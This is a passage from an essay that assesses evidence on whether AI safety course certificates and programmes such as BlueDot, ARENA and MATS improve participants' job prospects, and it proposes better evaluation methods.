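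Nearly all of the benefit went to people with poor job prospects. The researchers split people into three groups by their predicted chance of finding a job. In the lowest group, the reminder raised the share with a new job by about 1.3 percentage points, from 11%. It made no detectable difference in the highest group, where 32% found a job without it. The researchers also scored CVs from 1 to 100, with and without the certificate. The certificate added between 15 and 20 points to a weak CV and almost nothing to a strong one.

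The effect may be smaller than these results suggest. The reminder persuaded 2.8 more people in every hundred to share their certificate, and one more in every hundred found a job. If sharing caused the whole difference in employment, about a third of the extra sharers got a job because of it, which is a lot to expect from one line on a profile. The reminder may also have prompted some people to list jobs they already had on their profiles. To check for this, the researchers counted only jobs that began at least four months later, and found an effect that was about as large in percentage terms but less certain.

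Few AI safety applicants resemble the people who benefited from certificates in the Coursera experiment. AI safety applicants tend to have strong CVs, and people with strong CVs gained almost nothing in the experiment. Coursera's certificates were also often in computer science or data science, so an employer could take them as evidence of job skills, whereas a BlueDot certificate is mostly evidence of interest. AI safety employers also rely heavily on work tests.

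The finding that certificates help weak CVs more than strong ones probably does transfer to AI safety. A student with no relevant experience has more to gain from listing an AI safety course than a machine learning researcher does. But a fellowship that accepts 5% of applicants will usually still reject a weak CV that a certificate has slightly improved. The certificate is more likely to help with a volunteer role, a local group or a first internship.

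### A test nobody seems to have run

The most direct test would be to send employers pairs of applications that are identical except for an AI safety certificate. Economists have long tested other credentials this way. In *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market*, Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues sent fictitious CVs to real vacancies in business and health. Applicants with a business degree from a for-profit online college were 22% less likely to hear back than those with one from an unselective public college.

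There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that sent employers fake applications with and without AI safety certificates, and the field may be too small for one. If 20% of applications without a certificate led to an interview, and 23% of those with one, researchers would need about 2,900 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly 6,000 applications, while 80,000 Hours listed 3,654 adverts in the field in three years. Employers would also soon notice the fake applications, and reading them would waste the time of senior people, who are already in short supply.

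Asking people to judge candidates they know are invented would be cheaper. *Do MOOCs Make You More Marketable?* describes an experiment in which online workers chose between hypothetical web developers, some with certificates from online courses and others with traditional degrees. AI safety hiring managers could do the same with invented CVs, and each could judge dozens. But people may choose differently when they don't have to work with the person they pick.

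A fellowship could test whether courses influence mentors without inventing applicants, by hiding the courses on a random half of its real applications before mentors see them. MATS would be well placed to do this, but even if all 804 of its finalists had taken a course, it could reliably detect only changes of about eight percentage points or more in the share of finalists that mentors ranked.

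## What course providers report about jobs and introductions

Many people who take a BlueDot or ARENA course later work in AI safety, but the providers' figures don't show how many would have done so anyway. Neither provider has published a comparison with similar people who didn't take a course. The clearest cases of a course leading towards a job involve introductions and chance meetings, which only some participants get and don't depend on a certificate.

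### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact's most detailed study covers its second alignment course, from January 2022. BlueDot received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. It judged from their CVs and career plans that 18 of them already worked on AI safety. About two years later, BlueDot looked all 342 up online, sent a survey, and concluded that 123 were working more or less full-time on AI safety. It treats the difference of 105 as the number of people who entered the field.

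BlueDot gives the share as 37%, though 123 of 342 is 36%. A bigger problem is that 342 is the number of people offered a place on the course. BlueDot mostly didn't know who attended in 2022 or whether they did the reading, so the 342 must include some people who dropped out or never started. If few of them entered the field, the share among people who finished was higher than 36%. But any who did get AI safety jobs are included in the 123, even though the course can hardly have helped them.

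BlueDot also decided for itself who was doing "AI safety-motivated work", based on LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs. It did not publish its criteria or the survey's response rate.

BlueDot credits its course with bringing at most 20 of the 105 new entrants into AI safety. Those 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot writes in its analysis that "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, but counts all 20 in its conclusion. The other 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot believes the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them, but doesn't say how much sooner.

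Twenty people is about 6% of those offered a place. The course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total, so it cost £7,500 for each person whose career it changed. If "most" meant 12 people, the cost would be about £12,500 each. If the course were credited with all 105, it would be £1,400, so the estimate depends almost entirely on what those people would have done otherwise. Later courses cost more per student. BlueDot Impact's *Case for support 2024 2026*, a fundraising document, gives a cost of £1,200 per student in 2023 and a projected £550 in 2024. If 6% of students still changed direction because of the course, the cost for each of them would be about £20,500 in 2023 and £9,400 in 2024.

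The estimate of 20 could be too high, because ChatGPT came out ten months after the course began, and many people who had never considered working on AI safety became interested in AI over the following year. It could also be too low, because many people never act on tentative plans, and the course may have led some of the 85 to act on theirs. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, later wrote that a provider can never know which of its graduates' steps the course caused, because people sign up when they are already interested.

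BlueDot's selection probably explains little of the 2022 result, since it accepted 76% of applicants. But the applicants had selected themselves, and most of those who entered the field had wanted to before they started the course. The teaching was also basic, with a fixed reading list and a few open-ended discussion questions, and BlueDot struggled to find enough facilitators. BlueDot thinks its courses have improved a lot since then and expects them to have more impact. That is plausible, but it has not published a similar study of a later course.

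### Do a quarter of graduates get "impactful roles"?

BlueDot Impact now advertises that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course. It doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it followed or how it found out what they were doing. A three-month fellowship might count, and so might a new job at the AI company where the graduate already worked.

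BlueDot's other totals are hard to reconcile with this one.

| When | People trained | What BlueDot reports about them | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 course, checked in 2024 | 342 offers | 123 working about full-time on AI safety | 36% |
| 2025 | about 5,000 | around 1,000 in "high-impact jobs" | 20% |
| 2026, technical course | more than 10,000 | "100s" working on making AI go well | probably under 10% |
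| 2026, home page | not stated | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | 25% |

The 2025 figures appear in BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* and its job advert, *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist*. The "100s" come from BlueDot's description of its technical course. A quarter of 10,000 people would be 2,500, which few people would call hundreds. The number also seems to have fallen from 1,000 to hundreds while the number of people trained doubled.

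Different definitions could explain much of this. "Working on making AI go well" sounds narrower than having a high-impact job. The 5,000 people included biosecurity students, and a job in pandemic preparedness could be high-impact without having anything to do with AI. The 1,000 may also include people who already had important jobs, since BlueDot has taught government policymakers and technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The 25% may cover only people who finished recent courses or answered a survey. Timing matters too, because more than half of BlueDot's students have joined since the start of 2025 and some have had little time to change jobs.

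BlueDot Impact's wording may be loose. It described the 123 people from the 2022 course as working in "impactful AI safety roles", although the original study had said only that they worked on AI safety, which suggests that "impactful" may not be a demanding standard. BlueDot also wrote in a job board profile that "hundreds" of its graduates work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. If so, the total across the field should be considerably higher.

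The 25% does not measure an applicant's chance of getting a job through the course, because some graduates would have found work within six months anyway. Even if the figure were carefully measured, readers could learn little from it about the course's effect without a comparison group.

BlueDot Impact said in a 2025 job advert that it planned to place 1,000 people in high-impact roles that year. There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many it placed.

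### ARENA's figures

ARENA is more open about when its participants got their jobs. In its fifth round, in spring 2025, eight of 28 participants finished with confirmed offers of full-time technical AI safety work. ARENA noted that most of the eight already had their offers when they arrived and had come largely to get better at the work. It reported that four of 27 participants in the sixth round had offers to start or continue such work. In its summary of the seventh round, ARENA mentioned no confirmed offers but reported that four of 29 participants were in hiring processes, one as a direct result of attending.

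In ARENA's eighth round, six people arrived with job offers and another six were in hiring processes. ARENA attributed two of the latter cases to the participants being at the bootcamp and its London office. It calls these two "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither person had been reported as hired. They might also have met the same employers some other way.

These figures probably understate how much ARENA helps, because it surveys participants on the last day, when most have barely begun to look for work. In the eighth round, eight more people were applying for AI safety roles and five planned to. A survey a year later would measure the bootcamp's effect far better, especially if it also covered applicants who narrowly missed a place.

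Since its fifth round, ARENA has provided a certificate for LinkedIn, which it hopes will help participants' careers. The hiring processes it attributes to the bootcamp came about because people were there in person. Participants share an office, the London Initiative for Safe AI, with other AI safety researchers and fellowships, and eat lunch and dinner with them. People who hire also visit, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Matthew Wearden of MATS, who both gave careers talks during the eighth round.

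ARENA asked the 26 participants in that round what their most valuable gains were. They most often mentioned skills and knowledge (18 times) and personal connections (12 times), neither of which comes from a certificate. They mentioned confidence five times and career prospects four times.

### How BlueDot introduces people to employers

BlueDot Impact treats finding jobs for its graduates as part of its work. When it advertised for governance specialists in 2025, it expected them to spend 30% of their time on placement: getting to know hiring managers, connecting graduates with opportunities and tracking what happened to those graduates. In the same advert, BlueDot credited Adam Jones, who used to run the alignment course, with having "directly connected tens of promising graduates to impactful roles". BlueDot now has a small team called Talent Investing.

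BlueDot Impact gives the most help to the people it rates most highly. In 2024, it said it introduced the best students to experts after a course ended. BlueDot's *Startup studio* describes placing "the highest-potential people" in jobs at AI companies, governments and non-profits. One member of staff has made tens of introductions, but BlueDot trained about 3,500 people in 2024, so most graduates can't have had one from him. A typical graduate gets access to a Slack workspace where people post job leads, and can join an alumni directory.

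Under an older policy, BlueDot also offered employers application data, with participants' consent, to help them find candidates. It said that no money would change hands and that it would not share sensitive information such as diversity data. Recruiters could use the data only for "positive inferences", which protects people from having a bad application held against them. This can't make the process neutral, though, because a recruiter who has already contacted ten promising people has less reason to consider everyone else.

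BlueDot's 2024 fundraising document comes closest to describing a formal partnership with employers. It says BlueDot shares data with "partner organisations like Anthropic, Constellation, and GovAI" so they can find leads for open roles. (Constellation runs a research centre in Berkeley, and GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI.) No published agreement seems to reserve jobs for BlueDot graduates, guarantee them interviews or give them credit for the certificate. BlueDot's home page says hiring managers at "all the major AI companies and governments" recruit from its community, but doesn't name any or say how many people they have hired.

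A participant who wants an introduction should therefore give the staff a reason to remember them, such as good written exercises, useful contributions to discussions or a finished project.

### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

The missing comparison group is a problem across the field. In 2026, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited what 17 talent programmes, including BlueDot, ARENA and MATS, had published about their results. None had published outcomes for rejected applicants or any other comparison group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome.

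Unpublished evidence may be better than the public evidence. A member of MATS's staff replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the investigations. They may reassure funders, but people choosing between courses can't read them.

The auditor proposed a cheap way to fill the gap, called a regression discontinuity design. Programmes often score applicants and admit those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, except that only the first group got in. If that group does better later, the programme is a likely reason.

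Suppose a course scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 60 or more. In this invented example, 14% of the people who scored 60 to 62 work in AI safety eighteen months later, compared with 10% of those who scored 57 to 59. The course would appear to have raised the chance of working in AI safety by about four percentage points. Part of that gap might be due to the slightly higher scores, so researchers fit a trend on each side of the cutoff and measure the jump between the two trends at that point.

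Programmes could do this with applications they already have, though they would need a legal basis for reusing them. Many outcomes are visible on LinkedIn, so researchers would not need to rely on a survey. They should define success before looking at the results. Otherwise, a provider could choose the definition that made its course look best, or publish the study only if the result was good.

Small programmes would struggle to learn much from their own applicants alone. Even a simple comparison of 30 people admitted to ARENA with 30 who narrowly missed out would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30% to about 65% in the share working in AI safety. The auditor suggested pooling data from several programmes. BlueDot has far more applicants, so it might manage without pooling. Detecting the four-point difference in the example would take about 1,000 people on each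 side of the cutoff, and more once researchers allowed for the trend in scores.

A study like this would measure the value of a place on the course compared with whatever rejected applicants did instead, such as reading BlueDot's curriculum on their own or taking another course. That is the useful comparison for a prospective student, but it wouldn't separate the effects of the learning, the contacts and the certificate, since everyone admitted could get all three. Measuring the effect of the certificate alone would take something like the Coursera experiment, in which everyone had already finished a course.

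### Objections from the programmes

MATS replied to the audit that it mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers sooner, including people who would have got there eventually. This is a reasonable aim, and BlueDot makes a similar claim about the 85 people in its 2022 course who already wanted to enter the field. The auditor pointed out that researchers could test for such an effect by comparing how long people on each side of the cutoff took to find their first AI safety job.

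MATS was more worried about a stricter test, in which it would choose fellows at random from its best applicants. Its mentors are volunteers who pick their own fellows, and MATS doesn't want to give them weaker ones. It also doesn't want to wait 6 to 18 months for results when it thinks advanced AI may be only a few years away. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't change admissions.

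Another objection is that comparing applicants near the admissions cutoff would provide almost no information about the strongest participants. An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said the programme exists mostly for the best three participants in a group of 15, who might achieve more than the other 12 combined. The auditor answered that outstanding people are the most likely to succeed without a course, so taking one may make less difference to them than to someone who barely got in.

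Nobody has shown which of these views is right. A funder deciding whether a programme should exist needs to know about its best participants, and a study of applicants near the admissions cutoff can't provide that information. An applicant who expects to barely get in would learn more from such a study than from a list of the programme's most successful graduates.

The most important objection for certificates is that a programme can be useful even if it teaches nothing, because choosing strong applicants saves employers the effort of finding them. The auditor accepted this and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. Some of the apparent selection effect would then be a service to employers. Admission could also help participants if it leads an employer to interview them.

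ARENA has a good claim to provide this service because it uses a coding test and interviews. BlueDot is less strict and selects more for motivation than for skill. In early 2025, it accepted about 28% of applicants to its alignment course, 47% to its governance course and perhaps 60 to 70% to a five-day introductory course.

If a programme mostly provides screening, its value comes from the offer of a place rather than from finishing. One participant in the debate suggested that a programme that admits people by lottery from among those who pass its selection could give the losers a certificate saying they had passed. An employer who values ARENA mainly for its coding test and interviews should value such a certificate almost as much as one for completing the bootcamp.
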